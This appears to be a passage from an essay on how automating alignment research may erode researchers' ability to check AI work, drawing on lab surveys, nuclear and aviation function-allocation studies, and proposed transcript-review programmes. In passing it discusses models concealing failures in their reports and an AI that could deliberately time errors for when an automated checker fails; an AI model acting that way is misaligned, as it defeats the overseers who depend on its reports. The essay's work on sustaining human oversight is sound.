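The first premise is nearly true of writing code at Anthropic, but AI can take part in a task without taking it over. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of it. They also estimated that 27 per cent of what they did with Claude would not otherwise have happened, so using Claude for it did not reduce their practice. This extra work included building convenient tools and exploring ideas that would have taken too long by hand.

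Those answers are more than a year old, and the best models then were much weaker. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite Anthropic's estimate that by August 2026 Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the company's research and development. They point out that Anthropic can count Claude as leading a task even if the person supervising it doesn't understand the work.

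According to OpenAI's October figures, agents also fail often enough that researchers there still see plenty of broken experiments. A researcher can learn more from a broken experiment than from a successful one, but only by finding out why it broke. A researcher who tells a second agent to fix it may learn nothing. The first premise is therefore mostly true and becoming truer, though people who still investigate the failures keep a useful part of the work.

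### Whether people will keep the judgements

In 2025, Anthropic's staff generally kept high-level planning and decisions requiring "taste" for themselves, but many called the boundary a "moving target". Over six months, the share of sessions in which they used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for design or planning rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

A later test suggests that the boundary will keep moving. Ojha describes it in the newsletter *The Capitalist's Conscience*. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had gone somewhat off course, showed Claude models each session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had actually done. It rated the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, better than the researcher's actions 51 per cent of the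 time. By April 2026, the figure for Mythos Preview was 64 per cent.

This doesn't show that the models had better judgement than researchers. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so a second researcher might also have beaten the first more than half the time. A Claude judge may also favour the way Claude models write. But neither problem easily explains the improvement from one model to the next, since both models faced the same moments. Choosing the next step in a session is also a smaller decision than choosing next year's research, and models did much worse at the latter in TASTE, the benchmark of research proposals.

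If AI does come to judge research well, people's lost skill will matter less. But people might hand over the judgements because they wrongly believe AI makes them well. The loss would then matter more, because they would struggle to discover the mistake. So the worry can hold even if the second premise isn't strictly true. People who have handed over a judgement still need enough skill to tell whether they were right to do so.

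### What transcripts and failed runs can teach

The third premise sounds plausible in general terms, but it is worth asking what exactly a researcher would learn from the routine work.

In the invented test of whether a model conceals its failures, a researcher who reads 200 transcripts for the model's one-sentence reports may also notice things that nobody asked them to look for. The model might write in its working notes that it couldn't run the program, then leave this out of the report. Some of the supposedly impossible tasks might have a solution, or the model might remark that a task looks artificial. When a later summary gives a rate of concealment, this researcher will have several possible explanations in mind and will know which of them a quick look could rule out.

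Debugging training runs also teaches researchers which faults can produce a misleading result. Suppose a team trains a model to be more honest, and its score on an honesty test jumps overnight from 60 to 90 per cent. The model may have become more honest, but there are other possible explanations. The test questions may have got into the training data, the model may now refuse every difficult question while the grading program counts refusals as honest, or the grader may give full marks whenever it crashes. A researcher who has spent a day tracking down each of these faults will check for them before announcing the result.

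That researcher also has a sense of how often each thing happens. If seven of the last ten overnight jumps turned out to be faults, they have good reason to doubt the eleventh, but that reason won't appear in any report on the eleventh run. Someone who sees only results that agents have cleaned up never sees the seven faults, and may think sudden breakthroughs are common.

This requires researchers to see unselected results and find out what caused the strange ones, but not to write every line of code. A researcher who types the code for a hundred standard evaluations, all of which work, may learn much less than one who investigates five failures. So the third premise is too broad. People could give up a great deal of routine work with little harm to their judgement if they kept looking at unselected results and investigating the strange ones.

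### What researchers report

Anthropic's interviews contain some of the most direct evidence on whether this kind of learning is disappearing. One employee said that people debugging a hard problem by hand read documents and code that don't help solve it, but they are also "building a model of how the system works". The employee said this happened less now because Claude could go straight to the problem. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool but now asked AI how to use it, and so could no longer recall the details in conversation. A third worried about skipping the easy case before struggling with a harder one.

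In the interviews, a security engineer called a solution Claude had proposed "really smart in the dangerous way", like something from a very talented junior engineer. According to Anthropic, only someone with experience would have recognized the problem. The story doesn't show where the engineer's judgement came from, but it illustrates the kind of mistake people would need to catch.

But one employee said that exploring and testing ideas faster had sped up their learning. Another said they had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. A third admitted to getting worse at software engineering but thought the skills would come back if needed. Some occasionally worked without Claude to maintain their skills.

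These are opinions, and nobody tested the people who gave them. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, worked across the company rather than only on alignment, and didn't answer anonymously. They mostly talked about programming, whereas the argument is about judging research. People also can't reliably report this loss, because someone who has stopped noticing a certain kind of error won't know they are missing it. The reports of faster learning have the same weakness.

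More recent remarks are gloomier. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that human researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research driven by models, and that he barely looks at raw code. A colleague who posts as roon said that people at OpenAI had recently been left with no choice but to have one model read another's output. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

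The Anthropic employee has lost track of the current situation, which a good researcher could fix by reading the code for a week. Selsam's mention of will is more worrying, because a researcher who could catch up but never does will eventually lose the skill too.

Tests would give better evidence, but they are hard to design. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a 2026 post about an earlier paper, describes a plan to give AI safety researchers faulty AI outputs without warning and see whether they caught the flaws. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form. Even a good test would have to be repeated over time, with researchers who do different amounts of routine work, to show that automation had changed anything. Among the measures Anthropic and OpenAI have published, Bodkin and colleagues find none that covers how well staff understand their work. The nearest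 is how often people intervene in an agent's task, but a person can intervene because they understood the code or merely because it crashed.

### Work that never taught much

A sceptic could accept all the reports of lost skill and still deny the third premise by arguing that routine alignment research never trained anybody's judgement very well. Kahneman and Klein argue that experience produces sound intuition only when people get good feedback on tasks with regular patterns. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) describes alignment research as lacking clear "correct" answers to check. If so, researchers who stop doing it might lose little judgement.

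That description fits some alignment research much better than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, now a researcher at Anthropic, divides research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether an agreed measure has improved. In "normal science", they run experiments, test predictions and check the mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. He thinks people have a strong record in normal science and a fairly weak one in conceptual subjects such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, where disagreements can last for generations.

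The last column below applies Kahneman and Klein's conditions to his three kinds.

| Kind of research | Example from alignment | What routine work could teach |
|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | Make a model cheat less often on programming tasks | Much, and quickly, but mainly how to improve that number |
| Normal science | Find out why training a model to write insecure code makes it misbehave elsewhere | A good deal, because further experiments expose many mistakes |
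| Conceptual research | Decide which future threats matter most | Little directly, because the answer rarely comes in time |

Carlsmith thinks that much of alignment research is normal science, done under unusually favourable conditions. Researchers can inspect a model's internal workings, change them and repeat the experiment within hours, which a neuroscientist can't do with a brain. Someone who spends two years running such experiments gets plenty of feedback on what causes strange results, so the sceptic is wrong about a large part of the field.

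The sceptic's argument is stronger for conceptual research, which includes devising overall strategies and judging approaches that nobody can test yet. People disagree about which existing alignment research is good, as Carlsmith notes, and years of reading transcripts haven't resolved this.

His distinction is also a problem for the whole argument, because models can learn judgement from the same feedback that people do. A team can train a model on feedback that comes quickly, but neither people nor models learn much from feedback that takes years. The judgements left to people may therefore be mostly ones that routine work never taught.

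People can learn from far fewer cases than developers usually need to train a model, which limits this objection. A researcher may become suspicious of overnight jumps after seeing ten of them, but ten cases are very little training data. Routine experience could therefore remain useful to people for some time, until a model can handle rare or new kinds of failure without them.

Researchers also use facts from routine work when they make conceptual judgements. A researcher can probably better judge whether a model could conceal its aims for months if they know how models behave over an afternoon. Carlsmith points out that researchers could eventually test some ideas that began as pure theory, including ideas about deceptive alignment. But this dependence is weaker, because a researcher might get the same facts from a well-written report. The third premise is most convincing for interpreting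 experiments and spotting artefacts, and least convincing for deciding which threats the field should study.

### More results to judge

Researchers might also be able to develop judgement without routine work. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike argues that researchers gain enormous leverage once AI does the engineering, and this argument extends to learning. A researcher who runs twenty times as many experiments also judges twenty times as many results, which could be better practice than the old job provided.

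Anthropic's interviews provide some support for this. One engineer said that building something, arranging meetings and revising it used to take a couple of weeks, but could become a working session of a couple of hours. One researcher ran many copies of Claude on different approaches to the same problem. People using Claude like this find out sooner whether an idea works, and can compare it with ideas they would never have had time to try.

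How much they learn depends on how many of their judgements somebody checks. Suppose a researcher working by hand finishes 20 experiments a year and, because they debug each one, always learns whether a strange result was real. With agents, they judge 400 results a year. If someone properly checks 5 per cent of these, chosen at random, and tells the researcher the answers, the researcher gets feedback on 20 judgements, as before. If someone checks 20 per cent, they get feedback on 80. If nobody checks, they may simply become more confident. In general, the share that somebody must check to keep the amount of feedback constant is

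old number of results ÷ new number of results.

Leverage could therefore improve researchers' judgement, though they may learn somewhat less from each result. Hearing that result 212 came from a faulty grader teaches less than spending a day finding the fault. But a researcher could still do some of the checks personally, and so learn in both ways.

If each check takes a day, 20 checks a year take up a month of a researcher's working time. In a busy week the manager will be tempted to skip them, particularly if AI already catches most errors.

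Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show mathematically why even a sensible organization might give in to this temptation. In their model, people and an automated checker both look for errors. Human skill fades without practice, and practice costs money. A better checker leaves fewer errors for people to catch. An hour of practice then prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so the organization pays for less practice.

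The comparison covers three organizations that differ only in how good their checker is. These are the results for the weakest and the strongest checker, after a long period in which nothing has gone wrong.

| | Weakest checker | Strongest checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

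The organization with the strongest checker has stopped routine practice altogether. This is defensible, because over a long history, failures included, it misses only 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the organization with the weakest checker. It accepts a rare bad period in exchange for better and cheaper results the rest of the time.

This trade-off may be worthwhile for ordinary software. It is less worthwhile if an AI system might deliberately introduce errors, because the system could wait until the checker fails, when people miss nearly four errors in five. Gan and Gan mention this possibility, but their model doesn't include an AI that times its errors. They also warn that the evidence from medicine and aviation doesn't establish that the same thing happens when people review AI research.

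All the figures come from chosen assumptions, so they don't predict what Anthropic or OpenAI will do. But they do show that something else could supply what routine work supplies, so the fourth premise has to be that nothing else will. Whether that is true depends on whether somebody keeps paying for practice that seems unnecessary most of the time.

### Newcomers

The discussion so far has mostly concerned people who learned their skills before agents arrived. Newcomers may never acquire those skills.

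Several writers on AI research expect this. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to using AI throughout a research project, warns that junior researchers may not learn what makes evidence decisive if they delegate the planning of experiments. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that much of what researchers know never gets into their papers because they learned it by doing the work. It says models lack this knowledge partly for that reason, and newcomers who hand their tasks to models would lack it too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who use agents from the start may never develop the skills they need to take over when one fails. These predictions are reasonable, but they rest mainly on studies of other trades.

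Anthropic's staff gave mixed accounts of junior colleagues. A senior engineer who had learned to program "the hard way" usually knew what a correct answer should look like, and thought that someone earlier in their career would need deliberate effort to keep improving. Another was sad that juniors asked fewer questions, but said they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. Both accounts are seniors' impressions. If juniors do learn faster, the study did not measure whether they are learning to get results with Claude, to judge results without it, or both.

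Unlike surgery or aviation, alignment has experts who are themselves fairly new to the field. According to Transformer, about 100 researchers were working full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model in 2018, and six times as many were by 2025. At least five in six of the later group must therefore have joined in those seven years. The researchers who scored proposals for TASTE and those Chen and colleagues recruited had typically spent only a few years in the field.

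This could be reassuring, because if people can become useful judges of alignment research in two or three years, the field can replace lost expertise much faster than a hospital can replace a surgeon. It could also mean that the field has few people with deep experience to teach newcomers, or that its judgement isn't very good yet. The poor agreement in TASTE fits the last possibility, though there are other possible explanations.

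Some newcomers now learn by directing agents. Chen and colleagues did their study of ten alignment failures within the Anthropic Fellows Program, which brings people into safety research. A newcomer who starts with such a project leaves the training methods to agents and immediately practises the hard judgements, which a mentor can question. That might be a better education than a year of writing standard evaluations, but it might also produce researchers who can choose a benchmark without being able to tell when the grading program is broken.

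Hiring figures would help show how common each kind of start is. Africa's advice to stop recruiting people mainly to carry out specified work would close a traditional way into the field, but it was given to only one team. The growth Transformer reports is measured only up to 2025, just as agents were taking over the routine work, so it can't show their effect. A useful comparison would follow people who entered before and after that change, count how many found entry-level jobs, and later give both groups the same faulty experiments to examine without AI.

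### How long people must keep judging

If AI soon does alignment research better than people in every respect, it may not matter whether newcomers learn or experts forget. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks there is a better than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Two years is short enough that today's experts could surely remember what they need.

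But people don't necessarily have good reason to trust a model with safety just because it can train its successor. Carlsmith separates two milestones. At the first, AI can safely do all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. At the second, which he calls hand-off, people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe and good. Between the two, human supervision could still matter even if the AI is much better at research than its supervisors. So people need to keep their judgement until hand-off, and nobody knows how long that will be.

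Suppose that checking AI's research takes 70 per cent of the skill today's experts have, and that they stop practising altogether. The table gives the number of years before they are no longer skilled enough to check it. In the last column, the skill required also rises by 10 per cent a year because more capable models make subtler mistakes. All these rates are invented.

| Skill lost each year | Years, if the requirement stays the same | Years, if it rises 10 per cent a year |
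|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 3.7 |
| 5% | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 1.0 | 0.8 |

If the requirement stays the same, experts who lose 10 per cent of their skill a year will still be good enough at the end of 2028. For current experts, this is a serious objection to the fifth premise. The objection is weaker if their task keeps getting harder, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, but then even experts who forget nothing would fall short within four years, so leftover allocation would be only part of the problem.

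The calculation also leaves out how quickly people lose track of current work. The Anthropic employee who no longer knew what they had been doing reached that point in less than two years. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) worry that researchers could lose the detailed understanding of systems and code that they need to spot errors. A short transition doesn't protect against this and may make it worse, because everything changes faster and people have less time to catch up.

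Newcomers matter only in a longer transition. If training a researcher takes two and a half years, someone who starts in 2027 won't be ready by the end of 2028. In a ten-year transition, most of the people doing the checking might be those who are starting now. They would also have to start well before anyone noticed a need for them. In Gan and Gan's example, people lose 10 per cent of their skill in each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, so their skill must start about 37 per cent above the required level to stay sufficient until the training takes effect.

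Carlsmith would like a slower transition because he thinks it is extremely dangerous to do alignment research frantically while AI is rapidly improving itself. More time would let people check more carefully, but it would also give their skills longer to fade. Anyone who slows AI down therefore has more reason to spend some of the extra time keeping researchers in practice.

AI could also help people judge research that they couldn't judge alone. Carlsmith suggests testing this by having physicists who don't know string theory use AI to reproduce recent results in that field, which the AI hasn't seen either. If such methods work, people will need less skill. But he doubts that they would enable a crowd of ordinary online workers to evaluate new research in string theory, even if the workers could watch AI systems debate the issues. This kind of help seems to require some expertise, and a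 researcher who has lost too much of it may no longer benefit.

The hardest judgement for people to make may be whether to hand over the research itself. When a journalist from Transformer asked alignment researchers how they tested whether an AI system was ready to take on alignment research, they said they had no standard tests. They also knew of no public benchmark and no agreement on what would be good enough. Unless that changes, the decision will depend heavily on the opinion of experts who will by then have been away from routine work for longer than ever.

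Alignment researchers will make the final decision about handing work over to AI only once, so they can't learn to make it by repetition. But they will make many smaller ones first, such as letting AI grade a certain kind of transcript without human review. Each time, a team could write down beforehand what it expects to go wrong, then have people check a sample of the work some months later to find out how good its judgement about handing work over is.

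## Other ways to divide the work

Instead of leaving its researchers only the work that machines can't do, a company can either divide the work by a different rule or still automate the routine work but have people regularly do some of it for practice. Both options save less time than the leftover rule would.

### Eleven questions for a nuclear plant

In the early 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paid for a step-by-step procedure for dividing control of a power station between operators and automation. Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) set it out in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions to Human or Automatic Control*. They noticed that designers tend to automate as much as they can afford to without asking whether they should. An earlier study by the same firm found no published case of anyone allocating a whole system's functions in an orderly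 way, even though Defense Department rules required it.

For each function, a small team of engineers and human factors specialists asks these questions in order:

1. Must a machine do it, for instance because of radiation, speed or the law?
2. If so, can a machine do it?
3. Must a person do it, because of the law, a labour agreement, the owners' need to stay in control, or the lack of any workable machine?
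4. If so, can a person do it?
5. Is the function too broad to allocate as a whole?
6. Would a machine clearly do it better?
7. Would a person clearly do it better?
8. Should the person and the machine each do parts of it?
9. Should people get some of the tasks to keep them occupied, interested or informed?
10. Does the function need dividing again?
11. If nothing has settled the matter yet, which option is cheaper, or which do the designers prefer?

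Most of the rules from the start of this subject appear in the list. Question 3 includes the leftover rule, questions 6 and 7 are the comparison rule, and question 11 brings in cost. Question 9 matches none of them. Pulliam and colleagues explain that operators work from a mental model of the plant, which includes its last known state, and that automation takes away much of the information they need to update it. So the team looks for tasks that either a person or a machine could do well and that aren't demeaning, and gives some of them to operators who have time. It then reconsiders the tasks already given to machines, and gives some back to operators if they would otherwise know too little.

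The team makes these choices quickly and leniently, then tests them strictly. Among other things, it asks whether operators will always know the state of the plant and whether the job will satisfy them. Functions that fail these tests go back for redesign.

In the invented AI evaluation, the team might agree at question 6 that a machine should read the 2,000 transcripts, since no person could read them all. At question 9, the team would have to ask whether the researcher who judges artefacts still knows enough about what the model wrote. It might then return 200 transcripts to the researcher, as under the humanized rule.

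But the case for question 9 is weaker in a laboratory. Pulliam and colleagues argue that a plant may as well use its operators because "the operating crew is present and paid for". A nuclear plant needs operators on every shift in case something happens, so giving them useful work adds little expense. Alignment researchers seldom have idle hours, so reading transcripts takes time from their other work. A power station also runs for decades, whereas an alignment team would have to revisit several of the questions whenever a much better model came out.

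Pulliam and colleagues called the problem intractable and didn't expect to have solved it. They hoped at least to make designers think about allocation and write down their reasons. An alignment team could do this in an afternoon, and would then have a record of why it made choices such as no longer reading transcripts.

### Four decades of advice

In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role of Automation* (2025), NRC staff reviewed 123 works to see what had changed since then. Most of the works offered descriptive frameworks or mixed description with measurement, and about a quarter were mainly quantitative.

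The reviewers think it is still sound to match tasks to whoever can do them reliably, but they doubt that the old procedures suit new reactors. Some of these reactors cool themselves by natural circulation, so neither an operator nor a computer does that work. The old methods also assume a fixed division of tasks, while newer ones can shift tasks between operator and computer as conditions change.

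The reviewers report that many of the works warn against automating every task that can be automated, as the leftover rule prescribes. The usual advice is a moderate level of automation, in which the machine acts only after a person approves, or tells the person what it is doing in time for them to intervene. Of the 123 works, 111 discuss how to keep people involved, and the reviewers say all 111 favour changing the allocation over time.

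Such unanimity is a little suspicious. It shows what specialists recommend, and the evidence behind their recommendations varies. The reviewers also dropped the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 items, relying on reference lists to recover what they had missed, and left out research on driving. Many of the works recommend leaving decisions to people because machines don't yet have the judgement to make them. This is the leftover rule again, and it will stop protecting people's jobs once machines have that judgement.

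### Designing the joint work

Designers need a method to use complementary allocation, which Jordan recommended in 1963. Grote, Ryser and colleagues (2000) published one for automated workplaces, called *KOMPASS*. Grote, Waefler and colleagues (2002) explain the reasoning behind it in *The Theoretical Rationale of the STSD Tool*.

The method belongs to a tradition that began with British coal mines in the mid-20th century. Miners there had worked in small groups that organized their own work and shared pay for the coal they produced, and each miner had several skills. New machinery came with larger, specialized shifts, in which each miner was responsible for one task. Productivity fell, and researchers from the Tavistock Institute concluded that the new shifts handled disturbances badly because nobody had the skill or the incentive to deal with a problem that involved more than one task.

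KOMPASS therefore judges a division of work at three levels. The last column below applies it to alignment research.

| Level | What designers look for | A question for an alignment team |
|---|---|---|
| Person and machine | People can understand, predict and influence the automation | Can a researcher find out why the AI passed a transcript, and overrule it? |
| One person's job | A complete task, with planning, decisions, variety and chances to learn | Does anyone follow a question from the design of the test to the conclusion? |
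| The whole workplace | People can deal with a disturbance where it starts | Can the researcher who notices a strange result fix the test, or does the fault end up in a safety report? |

The people who will do the work take part in the design. Specialists first analyse the existing arrangement, then the whole group discusses how it thinks about automation before drawing up requirements for the new system. Grote and colleagues criticize the economic rule for ignoring costs that are hard to measure, such as lost know-how, and say that people's jobs are accidental by-products under both the economic and the leftover rules.

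This alternative most directly answers the complaint that leftover allocation ignores people, but it is also the vaguest. A team can agree that a job should offer chances to learn and still not know whether that means reading 20 transcripts or 2,000. It also takes meetings, and the requirement that people understand the automation may rule out the most capable system available.

A recent proposal for AI has this last problem. *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) suggests replacing one large AI system with many small ones, each simple enough for people to understand. Toni Waefler worked on both this proposal and KOMPASS. In the paper's example, a railway controller is dealing with a blocked line. Finding the trains due to pass the blockage in a given period would be a good task for one AI unit, but "Select the best rerouting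 strategy" would not, because it contains several unstated decisions. The controller keeps an active part in the work by setting priorities and deciding which units to use.

Dettling and colleagues haven't yet built or tested this. An alignment team that tried it would give up much of what makes research agents useful, their ability to work for hours on a loosely described problem. Anthropic's agents did worse at weak-to-strong supervision when researchers prescribed their steps. Small units might suit parts of a safety assessment better than the search for new training methods, because understanding each step of an assessment may be worth some lost performance.

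### Ten minutes by hand

A team can automate a task most of the time and hand it back to people now and then, instead of fixing who does it. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants spent three half-hour sessions in a flight simulation, steering and managing fuel while automation monitored the engines. They also had to notice when the automation failed.

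For the first 40 minutes, all three groups were poor at noticing failures. Then everyone in one group monitored the engines manually for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been noticing too few failures did so. The third group kept the automation on throughout. In the remaining 40 minutes, both groups that had used manual control noticed significantly more failures than before.

In a 2020 report on adaptive automation, the NRC put the improvement at about 66 per cent, which would take someone from noticing 30 failures in 100 to noticing 50. This is a large benefit for ten minutes' work. But the NRC found no other experiment that tested whether changing the allocation helps people handle failures, and called the support "quite limited". The participants weren't professionals, and 40 minutes is too short to show whether the benefit lasts. The experiment also concerns attention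 more than skill, since ten minutes by hand may remind people what to look at without teaching them anything new.

An experiment by Ryser (2003), described in the same NRC report, is more relevant to newcomers. Trainee operators ran a simulated chemical plant mostly by hand, mostly with high automation, or with a level of automation that varied between trials. Those in the varied group understood the role of the automation better than those in either of the other groups. This suggests that a new alignment researcher should do some evaluations by hand and some with agents. However, Ryser's result concerns understanding automation, and may not extend to running a plant well without it.

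Changing who does a task can also disrupt the work. The NRC describes an experiment in which switching Tetris between manual and automatic modes, in either direction, interrupted players' thinking. In another study, people who were already busy did worse when the level of automation kept changing. An alignment team would therefore do better to hand transcripts back in an ordinary week than in the days before a release.

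It is less clear who should decide on the change. Operators generally prefer to decide themselves, and in one study they performed better when they did, though their workload was higher. Researchers can already take work back from agents at any time. But some at OpenAI and Anthropic say they no longer look at the code or follow what is happening, so having them take work back on a schedule may be safer than relying on them to do it by choice.

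### Practising what the machine does

Bainbridge similarly suggested maintaining operators' skills by letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. She knew that some managers would find this laughable, and said they would then have to provide a simulator. Operators may like the idea. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual.

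Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that only fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. Alignment researchers seldom need fast reactions, so their simulator could be a folder of old experiments with known faults. A researcher would get the code, the transcripts and a surprising result, and have a day to find out what went wrong. Somebody would have to collect the cases and keep adding recent ones, because researchers may learn little about this year's models from faults in last year's.

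The main limit is that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the plant would behave. Bainbridge concluded that training should teach general strategies rather than specific responses, and thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. In alignment research, a general strategy might be to test every surprising result with a second method that doesn't share the first one's assumptions. Researchers can practise this on known faults, but the evidence that practice transfers badly is a reason not to expect too much from it.

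She also suspected that people who oversee the most successful automation might need the most training, because they seldom have to step in and so get little practice on the job. OpenAI's researchers still get plenty of practice, since their agents often fail or need help. If a company waits until its agents seldom fail before it sets up a practice programme, the programme will start just as practice on the job runs out.

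### What airlines do

Airlines have had to put this kind of advice into practice. *Flightpath Management* (2022), from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, gives airlines guidance on procedures and training, including manual flying. In the forum thread *AC 120-123*, a pilot who posts as bLizZuE quotes the guidance as encouraging pilots to fly the entire departure and arrival by hand at least periodically, and to practise with different combinations of the automation switched off. A separate FAA safety alert tells airlines to put its advice on manual flying into their operating policies and reinforce it in flight training and proficiency checks.

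Much of this is voluntary. EASA, the European regulator, states that the recommendations in its bulletin on manual flying aren't mandatory. The industry seems to accept the need for practice, however. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a regional safety advisory, reports an airline association's survey with 5,650 respondents, which concluded that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice. Such a survey measures what people in aviation believe, but doesn't test whether hand-flying on ordinary trips prevents accidents.

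Pilots who hand-fly may also be practising the wrong skills. An FAA working group, citing Casner's study, notes that the skills that erode quickly without practice are cognitive ones such as navigation. A pilot who switches off the autopilot but lets the flight computer navigate gets little practice at keeping track of the aircraft's position.

Alignment researchers could make the same mistake if they practise by writing routine code by hand, because typing a standard evaluation is their equivalent of holding the aircraft level. Some of Anthropic's staff said in 2025 that they occasionally worked without Claude to stay in practice. If the skill that matters is recognizing an artefact, a researcher could instead let an agent write all the code and spend the time working out why a result looks odd.

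Other alignment work comes close to this kind of practice. The people who chose benchmarks for the study of ten alignment failures had to read samples of questions and answers. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose audits of how well people understand AI-led research, and the plan to test safety researchers with faulty AI work was similar. These mostly check the work or the people, though anyone who takes part may also get some practice.

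### A hundred transcripts a week

In a regular programme, for example, an AI system might read 10,000 transcripts a week and decide whether each one shows a model hiding a failure. A researcher would then reread 100 of them, chosen at random. At six minutes each, this would take ten hours, or a quarter of a 40-hour week.

Suppose the AI misjudges 0.5 per cent of transcripts, or 50 a week. The researcher's sample will contain 0.5 of these errors on average. The chance that it contains any at all is

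1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent.

In about three weeks out of five, the researcher will therefore read for ten hours and find that the AI was right every time. There is a 13 per cent chance that this will happen four weeks in a row.

The reading is still useful because, after a few months, the researcher will know very well how the models normally write and what an honest report looks like. But one week's sample is a poor check on the AI. If its error rate rose to 2 per cent, four times the old rate, the researcher would still have a 13 per cent chance of finding no errors that week. Over a year of 50 working weeks, the researcher would read 5,000 transcripts and find about 25 errors, enough to place the true rate roughly between 0.3 and 0.7 per cent.

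Seeing twenty-five errors a year also gives the researcher very little practice at recognizing them. To see five a week, the researcher would have to read 1,000 transcripts, which would take 100 hours. It would take much less time to add known failures, meaning transcripts that the AI once misjudged and somebody later corrected. Similarly, according to the NRC's reviewers, baggage screeners in the United States periodically get training trials mixed in with real bags so that they stay able to spot very rare threats.

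The team could also have a second AI system mark doubtful transcripts. Suppose it marks 200 a week, including 30 of the 50 errors. All three plans take ten hours.

| What the researcher reads | Known failures | New AI errors expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random transcripts | 0 | 0.5 |
| 90 random, 10 known failures | 10 | 0.45 |
| 50 random, 40 marked as doubtful, 10 known failures | 10 | about 6 |

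The last plan gives by far the most practice, but 20 of the 50 errors each week get past both AI systems, and these may be the ones the team most needs to know about. The researcher can find them only among the random transcripts, about one every five weeks when reading 100 and one every ten weeks when reading 50. Known failures don't help here, because they are errors someone has already found.

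Adding failures can also mislead the researcher. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The team can avoid most of this by telling the researcher that the set contains old failures, identifying them after each judgement, and leaving them out of the AI's error rate. A researcher who knows that a tenth of the transcripts are failures will probably still raise more false alarms, as radiologists did when cancer was common.

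The researcher should also write down a judgement before seeing the AI's. Bainbridge noted that plants used to make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but that people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. A researcher who agrees with an AI's verdict 100 times in a row could likewise start agreeing without thinking about the verdicts.

### Cost, speed and neglect

The ten hours of weekly reading cost $1,500 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. That would buy 375 hours of an agent's time, but it is a small sum for a large AI company. The researcher's attention is scarcer than money, and Leike's argument about leverage suggests that ten hours spent directing agents could produce a great deal of research.

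A manager might try to save time by splitting the reading among 20 people. Each would read five transcripts in half an hour, but would come across a new error only about once every 40 weeks. The sample would be just as good a check on the AI, but hardly anyone would get useful practice. It would be better for a few people to read a lot for several months and then swap with others.

People can practice without slowing research down if they do it after the results are out. Checking needs to happen earlier, because an error that a researcher finds three weeks after a model's release may already have done harm. A team that wants the same ten hours to serve as both practice and checking has to do the reading before it decides, and accept the delay.

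The hardest objection to answer is that the team will neglect the reading. When a deadline approaches, someone will suggest skipping it this week, and in most weeks they can point out that the last sample contained no new errors. If the team agrees, nothing visible will go wrong. The company could refuse to approve a release until a month's reading is complete, much as airlines test pilots regularly whether or not anything has gone wrong. But the people who could impose that condition often want the release themselves.

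A programme that took less time would be more likely to survive. The team could borrow an idea from Parasuraman and colleagues, who gave manual control in one of their groups only to people who were monitoring badly. Suppose ten researchers each take a two-hour test every four weeks. The test has 20 transcripts, ten of which contain known failures, and only researchers who miss more than three of the failures do the weekly reading. If three people fail the test, the programme takes 140 hours over the four weeks, compared with 400 if everyone reads every week.

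A test of only ten failures is crude. Someone who catches only 60 per cent of failures would pass 38 per cent of the time, and someone who catches 80 per cent would fail 12 per cent of the time. The team would have to combine several months of results before excusing anyone from the reading, and it would still be testing people only on the kinds of failure it already knew about.
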